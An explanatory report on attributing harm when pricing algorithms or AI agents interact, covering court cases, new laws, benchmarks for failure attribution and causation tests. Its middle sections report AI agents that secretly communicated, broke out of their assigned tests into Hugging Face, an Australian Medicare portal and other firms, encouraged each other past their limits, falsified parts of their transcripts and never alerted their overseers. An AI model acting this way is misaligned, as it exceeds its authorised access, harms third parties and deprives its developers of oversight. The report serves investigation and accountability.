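Two federal appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about hotel pricing software from one supplier, Cendyn. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, the Third Circuit ruled on 29 July 2026 that guests of six Atlantic City casino-hotels could proceed with their case, reversing a 2024 trial court decision against them. Both courts were ruling on requests to dismiss a complaint, a stage at which judges assume the alleged facts are true and decide only whether they would amount to a violation.

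| Issue | *Gibson* (Las Vegas) | *Cornish-Adebiyi* (Atlantic City) |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Each hotel supplied its own, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used it to advise rivals | Cendyn allegedly combined the hotels' current data and used it to advise all of them |
| Acceptance of recommendations | About 90%, according to Cendyn's marketing | About 90%, and Cendyn allegedly scored each hotel on how often it overrode a price |
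| Knowledge | Knowing that rivals used the software was not enough | Each hotel allegedly knew that the advice relied on everyone's private data |
| Claim on appeal | The separate licences together raised prices | The hotels conspired through Cendyn |
| Outcome | Dismissed | Proceeds to the gathering of evidence |

The acceptance rate can't explain the different outcomes, since it was the same in both complaints. A hotel may accept 90% of recommendations because they are good. The alleged obstacles to rejecting them are more informative. In Atlantic City, hotels were supposed to use a special override only in times of "need and extreme circumstances". That looks more like a way to make hotels comply than like advice, although staff using the Las Vegas software also needed permission to override a price.

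The rulings depended most on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. The Ninth Circuit compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests like. All the hotels may charge more as a result, but each still has the same incentive to compete for guests. The comparison fails if the firm also shares each hotel's bookings and plans with the others, and the court acknowledged in a footnote that its analysis might then change. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims based on pooled, sensitive data can survive a motion to dismiss and that claims without it fail.

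The Third Circuit accepted that each Atlantic City hotel could have joined a common plan if it knew that rivals' private data shaped its prices, followed those prices, and expected the rivals not to undercut it. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the trial court had counted the hotels' adoption of the software at different times over 14 years against the guests. The guests also alleged that room rates had risen together even as occupancy fell, which is odd behaviour for hotels competing to fill rooms.

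Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Arnold & Porter consider them largely reconcilable, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim on appeal and never alleged pooling. *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes an arguable split that might interest the Supreme Court, which declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026. Arnold & Porter's reading seems better, because both courts placed so much weight on the data.

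The Third Circuit made attribution easier in one respect by letting the guests obtain evidence from the companies without first explaining how the algorithm worked. Outsiders can rarely explain a secret algorithm at the start of a case. But the ruling doesn't establish that the software is unlawful, or even how it works, as Baker McKenzie (2026) stress.

### Separate contracts and a joint effect

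*Gibson* also makes it harder to use competition law against interaction harms. The guests argued that the hotels' licences raised prices "in the aggregate". The Ninth Circuit answered that courts can't combine independent agreements in this way unless each one has its own effect on competition.

The German petrol stations show what this test can miss. When two neighbouring stations both licensed the software, their margins rose, yet neither licence would have had any effect without the other. A court could avoid missing this effect by taking the first licence as given and asking what the second added. But then each station could blame the other, as the suspects in the flash crash could.

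In reaching its answer, the court also held that a company's independent decision to charge more does not in itself harm competition. Even a perfectly measured interaction contrast would therefore not prove a violation.

### Eturas and the unread message

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered how much a company has to know to be liable. Eturas ran an online booking system for travel agencies in Lithuania. In August 2009 it sent the agencies a message through the system, announcing that discounts on online bookings would be limited to 3%, and then changed the software accordingly. Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law. Several agencies replied that they had never read the message.

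The court held that an authority may presume an agency took part if the agency knew what the message contained and did nothing. The agency can rebut the presumption by showing that it objected to Eturas, told the authorities, or systematically gave larger discounts. But evidence that Eturas sent the message isn't enough by itself to prove that an agency knew what it contained. The authority also can't infer participation from the technical limit in the software without other evidence that the agency tacitly agreed.

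This rule is workable when somebody announces the restriction. Programs that learn by trial and error to follow each other's price cuts send no message, so there is no obvious moment to object. The rule also had the awkward side effect of making an agency that ignored its messages safer than one that read them and hesitated.

### Should the outcome be enough?

The disagreement about punishing companies for an outcome is much older than pricing software. In *The Definition of Agreement Under the Sherman Act* (1962), Donald Turner argued that a seller with few rivals can't sensibly set a price without considering how they will respond. He thought a court that prohibited this would be ordering the seller to behave irrationally, and would end up regulating prices itself. Richard Posner replied in *Oligopoly and the Antitrust Laws* (1969) that sellers who keep prices high without talking to each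 other have still chosen to do so, and that the threat of punishment could change their choice. But as a judge in a 2015 case about text message prices, Posner wrote that such silent collusion is not illegal.

Software has strengthened the case for liability, because customers pay the same extra amount whether managers meet to fix prices or buy programs that make meeting unnecessary. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026) accuses big businesses of wanting to use algorithms for cartel behaviour that would otherwise be illegal. The American Antitrust Institute, which advocates strict enforcement, asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *Gibson* in October 2025. Goerlich and colleagues point out that the Justice Department has supported plaintiffs in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations, though on the theory that the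 companies had agreed.

The opposing fear is that ordinary competition would become risky. The Ninth Circuit described pricing for maximum profit as "how one competes". It warned that the Las Vegas guests' rule would stop companies from using the same service providers as their competitors, and might force some to settle for worse ones. Prices also rise for innocent reasons. A hotel that had been undercharging on busy weekends would raise its rates after installing good software, even if it had no rivals.

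Turner's objection is weaker for software than for managers. A court cannot order a manager to forget what a rival will do, but it can prohibit a particular rule in a program and have an expert check the code. The RealPage settlement does this by requiring equal limits on increases and decreases. The objection about innocent price rises is harder to answer, because distinguishing better pricing from weaker competition requires a comparison like the German one. Few companies could make that comparison before buying a product. Rules about what software may do therefore seem fairer than fines for high prices, at least until such comparisons become routine.

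### New laws in California and New York

California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in October 2025, and neither made high prices an offence. California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing another company to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices.

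The first prohibition mostly restates existing law, since the conspiracy was already illegal. Plaintiffs in California also no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the companies, and this procedural change may matter more. It should allow more cases to reach the stage at which companies hand over evidence, though plaintiffs must still prove a conspiracy or coercion to win.

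New York's law covers only rental housing but goes further. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning it collects rents or similar information from two or more landlords, processes it, and recommends rents or lease terms. Suppliers may not use such software to facilitate an agreement not to compete. Landlords may not set rents based on its recommendations if they know it performs this function or recklessly disregard the possibility that it does. The ban applies whether or not the information is private, so it covers some software that the RealPage settlement would allow.

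The "reckless disregard" standard also makes ignorance less protective. A New York landlord who never asks where the recommendations come from runs a risk that the Lithuanian agencies that had not read their messages did not. But the landlord only has to find out what data the software uses. Nobody has to investigate whether rents in the neighbourhood rose because several landlords were using it.

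### Why leniency programmes miss these harms

Competition law has no general duty to report a cartel. The closest equivalent is leniency, which protects the first member to confess from punishment. In the EU, the first company to report a secret cartel can avoid any fine, and later ones can have theirs reduced. In the US, the first company to report can avoid criminal prosecution for itself and its cooperating employees. Since 2022, the US programme has required companies to report promptly once they discover the offence, so a company that waits can lose this protection.

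The offer works by making cartel members afraid of one another. Suppose that staying in a cartel would earn a company another €10 million, that the fine is €50 million, and that the authority has a 10% chance of finding the cartel unaided. The expected fine is €5 million, so staying silent is more profitable. If there is also a 30% chance that another member confesses first, the chance of a fine rises to 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37%, and the expected fine rises to €18.5 million. Confessing is then the better choice, and every other member can do the same calculation.

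A company can weigh whether to confess only if it knows it is in a cartel. The Lithuanian authority opened its investigation after one of the travel agencies came forward with information, which the agency had because the limit on discounts had been announced to it. A German petrol station couldn't see the joint effect, so it had nothing comparable to hand over. Its rivals had nothing to confess either, so it had no reason to fear that one of them would confess first.

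A company that becomes suspicious still has little reason to come forward. If the programs adapted to each other without any agreement, there is no offence, so the company gains nothing from immunity. Where the law is uncertain, as it was for landlords who shared data through RealPage, a report could lead customers to sue over conduct that the company considers legal. The US programme protects against criminal charges, but the government's case against RealPage was civil. Because liability often depends on knowledge, lawyers may also advise a company not to study how its software affects rivals' prices, although such a study is the most likely way for a participant to discover the harm.

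## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face noticed within days but could not tell whose agents they were. The plaintiffs in the rent and hotel cases, by contrast, could name the companies that used the software.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can attack software, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization.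 According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

### How far this is an interaction harm

METR believes that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. They divided the work, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to learn something for the group. The agents also weakened each other's restraint. One agent quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* recognised that the attack was outside its assignment but continued because its peers were doing it. Occasionally agents restrained each other, as when one dropped a plan to contact a real person after another objected. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered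 alerting OpenAI, and none did.

Still, the intrusion is an imperfect example of harm that arises only when AI systems interact. Each agent that took part broke limits OpenAI had set for it, so its behavior was unacceptable even on its own. The agents also came from a single developer. About 95% ran on one internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

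It is also uncertain how much of the damage required a group. Individual agents made several of the breakthroughs the attack depended on, and hundreds of others joined afterwards. Measuring the effect of communication would require repeating the test with agents that really were isolated and counting the intrusions. The outside investigators could not do this because OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, even for its own researchers. The claim that the damage depended on the group is therefore a plausible reading of the records, but no such comparison supports it.

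A clearer interaction took place between the model and the test, when very persistent agents met impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. A few broken tasks do little harm if a model gives up on them, and persistence is useful when tasks have solutions. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Those 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, though some imbalance was to be expected because stuck agents ask for help more often.

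### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security inquiry after agents cause an outage in an internal system. |
| 7 July | OpenAI allows the tests to resume. |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out. |
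| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags odd activity in its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public. |

Hugging Face detected the attack with automated monitoring and then used AI to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own servers. The reconstruction took hours instead of days, but it covered only what the agents had done inside Hugging Face. Three days after shutting the agents out, the company still did not know whether they ran on a commercial service or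 a downloaded model. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two teams made contact. But OpenAI's alert came six days after Hugging Face had stopped the agents and three days after the public announcement. The agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered it. The announcement presumably helped OpenAI's staff by giving them a known intrusion to compare with what they were seeing. Attribution might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had not disclosed the intrusion or if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

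OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. The people who led the inquiry of 5 July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in late May, so the tests resumed while the agents could still find each other. Such a warning can get lost even more easily between separate companies that have no reason to talk to each other.

The agents' motive was still unsettled after they had been identified as OpenAI's. OpenAI first said that the models were after the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR concluded that most already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Because it would not, the attack could not have improved their scores.

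Outsiders often have even less evidence. In another case in 2026, agents edited a German wiki, and about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The Next Web pointed out that anyone can name an account after an AI company, and that many other customers use the same cloud.

Public databases may not record the attribution even after investigators have established it. The OECD's incident monitor has a machine-written entry titled *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*. It names OpenAI but not Hugging Face, and lists the AI system's task as event detection, reasoning and planning. A network of agents is mentioned in the summary but not in any of the entry's categories.

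### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI invited METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The original plan was two days on OpenAI's premises at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI asked them back twice in August, bringing the total to six days. The first set of transcripts covered about 285 agents. By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

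OpenAI limited the scope of METR's work to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI had handled its inquiry. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR could describe the terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

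Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, and most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. The only falsifications the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to some of its systems. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

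Three people could not read all this in six days, so they relied on AI to do most of the reading. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Greenblatt was only half joking when he called the effort a "slop-vestigation". METR defends the approach by saying that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time without AI. That is surely true, but it is also a reason to allow more time and to use a second model from another developer.

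Critics objected mainly to OpenAI's control over the process. Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who said that as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They called for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in a September letter whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information. According to The Decoder, METR had called after OpenAI's first statement for independent investigators to be able to run the models, read full transcripts and interview staff. METR eventually got most of the transcripts and some of the staff's time, but no access to the main model.

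METR replied to this kind of criticism in advance. It praised OpenAI for letting outsiders in early and for providing more data on request, and said that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". In a footnote, the investigators disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in the future, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions.

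The admission is to their credit, but it is also the best evidence for the critics. The pressure probably affected the tone more than the findings, since the report openly describes what the agents did and its own weaknesses. The narrow scope was a bigger problem because it excluded the question of why OpenAI took so long to notice, so the only account of the missed warning in May is OpenAI's own. After the flash crash, by contrast, regulators chose their own questions and could demand records from every firm involved.

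### Slower disclosures to Australia and about Google

OpenAI went public two days after its alert in July. Two other breaches came to light much more slowly.

| Victim | Break-in | Developer learns of it | Developer tells the victim | Public learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Australian government | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | Late September |
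| Three companies (Google's model) | May | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September |

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI discovered this only when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older tests, and it then took nearly four more weeks to email a public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) gives the total delay as 84 days. The government agency that read the email on 11 September did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

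OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. Its own conduct in July is the best argument against waiting. In its first statement about Hugging Face, OpenAI gave a doubtful account of the agents' motive but disclosed that the agents were its own. Hugging Face needed to know that most and could not find it out alone.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies while Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models, was testing it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months and confirmed the breaches only when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google did contact the affected companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), so the known delay was in telling the public.

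Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had caused similar breaches in Irregular's tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Irregular traced them all to one issue and told the four developers in late July, after which each disclosed separately. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. The fault thus lay partly in this incomplete agreement, and only Irregular, as the shared supplier, could see that four apparently separate incidents had one origin.

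The victim had already gone public in the case that OpenAI disclosed fastest. That may be a coincidence, because the attack on Hugging Face was also the most serious of the three. But a developer has less to gain from silence once people are looking for the culprit. (Whether EU law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack is disputed, and the EU's AI Office has opened an inquiry.)

### Tracing an agent through the vendor's logs

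*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses the Hugging Face case to define a general problem. The victim can see what an agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor, which hosts the model, has logs that identify the account behind each session but doesn't know which session did the harm. Investigators can usually match the harm to an account by ordinary means, but each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations, and agents may cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

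The proposed solution relies on the fact that an agent passes what it reads to its model, so that a copy ends up in the vendor's logs. For a deployer who isn't trying to hide, it works as follows:

1. An authorised party, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, places several distinctive strings of text where the agent will read them. One example is the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a customer support message.
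2. The authorised party notes when the agent reads them.
3. It sends the strings and a narrow time window to the vendor.
4. The vendor searches its logs for model calls in that window that contain enough of the strings, and finds the session and account that made them.

False matches should be rare, because six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion combinations and the search looks for several strings at once. In tests with real agents, Chocron and colleagues found near-perfect detection when the deployer did not try to evade it. They also developed a variant for deployers who do, which relies on the meaning of the content instead of exact words.

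Hugging Face could have used this even after it had locked the agents out. METR found that some agents read and discussed the resulting error messages, so a code in those messages would have reached the model. Hugging Face would still have had to ask every major vendor, because it did not know which one to suspect. OpenAI would have had to search the logs of its internal tests as well as those of its customers.

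The method can't trace an agent whose deployer runs the model on its own machines, because no vendor has a log of the calls. Self-hosting is already practical, as Hugging Face showed when it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for its investigation. The method does cover open-weight models hosted by another company. It also depends on vendors keeping logs and answering requests honestly.

If one agent reads a code at Hugging Face and repeats it to others, the code will appear in the logs of agents that never accessed Hugging Face. A match then proves only that an agent received the code, and investigators would need the order of the log entries to work out which agent read it first. The spread would also be useful to the vendor, because finding the code in hundreds of sessions that were supposed to be isolated is strong evidence that the agents are in contact.

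## Experiments on finding which AI agent caused a failure

After investigators learn whose agents took part in an incident and obtain the agents' logs, they have to work out which agent's actions led to the harm. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models can do this by reading the logs of failed runs. In a typical failed run, a team of agents researches a question on the web and gives a wrong answer. These tests are easier than an investigation across several companies because one developer holds the whole team's log.

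### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues published Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs. Human experts labelled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table of rankings. At step 16, another agent compared the lists and overlooked *Demon Slayer*. At step 19, the team answered five instead of six. The experts attributed the failure to step 16, since the table was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake.

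Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model read a log. The model can read the whole log at once and name an agent and a step. It can read one step at a time and stop at the first one it judges decisive. Or it can repeatedly narrow the log to the half it judges to contain the mistake, until one step is left. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, according to Du and Chen (2026) in *AUDITA*.

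Deng and colleagues repeated all three methods with newer models and added their own, DeFA. It maps which steps used information from which earlier steps, then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. These are the results with the model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
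| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

A model that reads the whole log at once usually picks a step close to the one that caused the failure, but seldom the exact step. That is good enough for a developer, who will read the surrounding steps anyway. It is less useful for determining which company's agent caused the failure, because agents take turns and the neighbouring step often belongs to a different agent.

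### What each agent had read

The Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed for this reason. They collected 220 new failures with complete logs, which include each agent's instructions, the messages it received and the results from its tools.

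A model that could search the complete logs identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When the researchers hid the inputs and the description of the system, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised step accuracy to 33%. In all these tests the model also had the correct answer to the task, which investigators of a real failure may not have.

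Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, concentrate on the points where one agent uses another's information. Their method works in three stages:

1. For each step, a model estimates which earlier steps it depends on.
2. For the likeliest of these links, the model judges whether the receiving agent used the information faithfully, misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one.
3. The model reads the whole log again together with these findings and picks the decisive step. It may pick a step that the second stage did not flag.

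The second stage improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over using a map of the links alone. The gain is modest, but it supports the idea that knowing where information came from isn't enough to tell which agent got it wrong.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Natural failures are slow to label, so researchers also create failures by planting a single error in a run that would otherwise succeed. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 such runs. Step accuracy on planted errors is far higher than on natural failures:

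| Method | Natural failures | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| BLADE | 31.0% to 54.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |
| RecordRoute | 27.1% | 90.9% |

BLADE offers the closest comparison because its lowest natural score and highest planted score both come from runs of the same agent system, Magentic-One. The gap is widest in *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simple program to rank the steps of a log by the words and word fragments in them.

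Part of the difference comes from traces left by planting errors in the runs. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined one agent system in *Who&When Pro* whose logs normally include the agent's reasoning. In 310 of its 311 runs, the reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning is almost always right, regardless of what the log says. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps.

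Models without such training mostly didn't use this trace, so it probably doesn't explain DeFA's 80%. Planted errors may just be easier to spot than natural ones. On another benchmark, a program that used only the words of the current step found 66% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, an older language model that read the log up to that step, found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones.

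The results on natural failures are therefore the better guide. The best methods now identify the right agent in about two thirds to three quarters of runs, and the right step in about a third to a half. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better. Even so, a method that picks the wrong agent in one run out of four can help a developer decide where to look first, but it is not a sound basis for holding a company responsible.

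### The assumption of a single culprit

A planted error has one culprit by construction, and the benchmarks of natural failures also ask for one agent and one step. When several mistakes contributed, the researchers need a rule for choosing among them, and their rules differ. In the hospital example, where triage software A and bed software B together cause more dangerous delays than their separate effects add up to, three published rules could each name a different culprit:

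- Who&When takes the earliest decisive mistake. A ranks a patient before B assigns a bed, so this rule points to A.
- *DCFA* (2026) takes the mistake whose correction would reduce the failure most, if no single correction would prevent it entirely. Removing B averts more delays than removing A, so this rule points to B.
- Chen and colleagues take the point where somebody responsible for catching the mistake failed to do so. If the hospital's nurses should have rechecked the patients in the distant ward, this rule points to the hospital.

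Each rule is reasonable for a developer deciding what to repair first, but its result can mislead anyone who reads it as a finding about who caused the harm.

Human experts also disagree about which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. For example, one might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept a program written straight away.

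Some of this disagreement is probably oversight, since anyone who reads a log of 33 steps (the average for hand-built teams) will miss things. Agreement also depends on the question, and is higher when experts have to choose a single step. Chen and colleagues found that, before any discussion, experts' agreement on the step was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They still had to settle the uncertain cases by discussion.

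In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier tests suggested. They ran each model several times, ranked the steps by how often it picked them as the cause, and compared this ranking with the experts' votes. All the models did much better than chance. This scoring is more lenient than asking for one exact step, so the scores don't prove that the models are good enough at attribution. The answer format is more useful than the scores because, unlike a single name, a ranked list with the number of votes for each step shows an investigator how contested the attribution is.

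### Causation in the hospital example

Courts usually begin with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. The hospital has 12 dangerous delays per 1,000 patients with both products, 3 with A alone, 5 with B alone and 2 with neither. Removing A would prevent 12 − 5 = 7 delays, and removing B would prevent 12 − 3 = 9. These reductions sum to 16, but the two products together add only 12 − 2 = 10 delays.

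In the simplest explanation for the overlap, 2 of the 12 delayed patients would have been delayed anyway, 1 was delayed by A alone, 3 by B alone, and 6 only because the hospital used both products. Those 6 are the interaction contrast, and all 6 count against each product, as the whole interaction did against each suspect in the flash crash example.

The "but for" test has the opposite problem when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house, each large enough to do so alone. The house would still have burned if only one of them had occurred, so the test counts neither as a cause. Lawyers developed the NESS test for such cases. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without it.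 Each fire counts as a cause because it forms a sufficient set by itself.

The same thing could happen in the hospital, where either product alone might have been enough to delay one of the patients. The four rates stay the same if 2 patients were delayed anyway, 2 only by B, 1 by either product and 7 only by both together. Leaving aside the first 2, A is then a NESS cause of 8 delays and B of 10, compared with 7 and 9 under the simpler explanation. The rates fit both explanations, so somebody would have to reconstruct individual cases to tell them apart.

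NESS identifies contributors but does not measure how much each contributed. Du and Chen use a graded version that matches NESS in the incidents they studied. A party scores 1 if removing its action alone would have prevented the harm, and 1/2 if one other party's action would also have to be removed. In the hospital, A and B would each score 1 for a patient whose delay required both of their actions, and 1/2 for a patient whom either action alone would have delayed. These scores measure involvement and need not add up to 1.

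### Shapley shares

Shapley values, which come from game theory, sum to the total. Each party's value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could have joined.

| Order of installation | Delays added by A | Delays added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 − 2 = 1 | 12 − 3 = 9 |
| B, then A | 12 − 5 = 7 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

Each product's share of the 10 extra delays is its separate effect, 1 for A and 3 for B, plus half of the 6 delays from the interaction. This gives shares of 4 for A and 6 for B.

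*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same method to steps in an agent's run. In one artificial test, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time made each look fully responsible if the other mistake stayed in place, and almost irrelevant if the agent also redid the other step. The Shapley shares were 0.44 and 0.45, close to the even split Shah had built into the test. The method has passed only artificial tests like this one, where the answer was known in advance.

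Shapley shares do not measure fault. The formula splits the interaction equally because it treats the parties alike, without assessing blame. The shares also depend on which parties are counted as contributors. Suppose that nurses' rounds in the distant ward would have prevented the 6 joint delays and no others. If the hospital's decision not to schedule rounds counts as a third contributor, the same 6 delays are split three ways, and the shares become 3 for A, 5 for B and 2 for the hospital.

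Fault also depends on facts the rates don't include, such as who knew of the danger and who had promised to check for it. Du and Chen therefore report four things separately: a party's duty, whether the party breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm resulted. A and B both made a difference, even if neither breached a duty.

### When a rerun is reliable

To find out what would have happened without a particular agent, researchers have to run the systems again without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that no one can tell from a finished log whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only the suspected cause and let the run continue.

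Restoring a system accurately is difficult, and an investigator who compares the restored copies only with one another can miss errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments from test runs in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each moment five times, and the five copies always behaved identically to one another. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

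The final scores were the same in every case, so this error might not have changed a verdict. A single rerun is not enough with commercial language models, because their answers can vary even at the most predictable setting.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

An outage at Amazon's cloud business on 19 and 20 October 2025 shows how much easier attribution is when one company has all the records. The outage involved ordinary automation rather than AI agents. In a summary published within days, Amazon traced it to the system that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other services depend on. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for these addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so the system keeps working if one copy fails.

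1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor finally reached the main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor, cleaning up after its own update, deleted the old plan because it was many versions behind.
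5. The main address was now empty, and the automation could not repair it.

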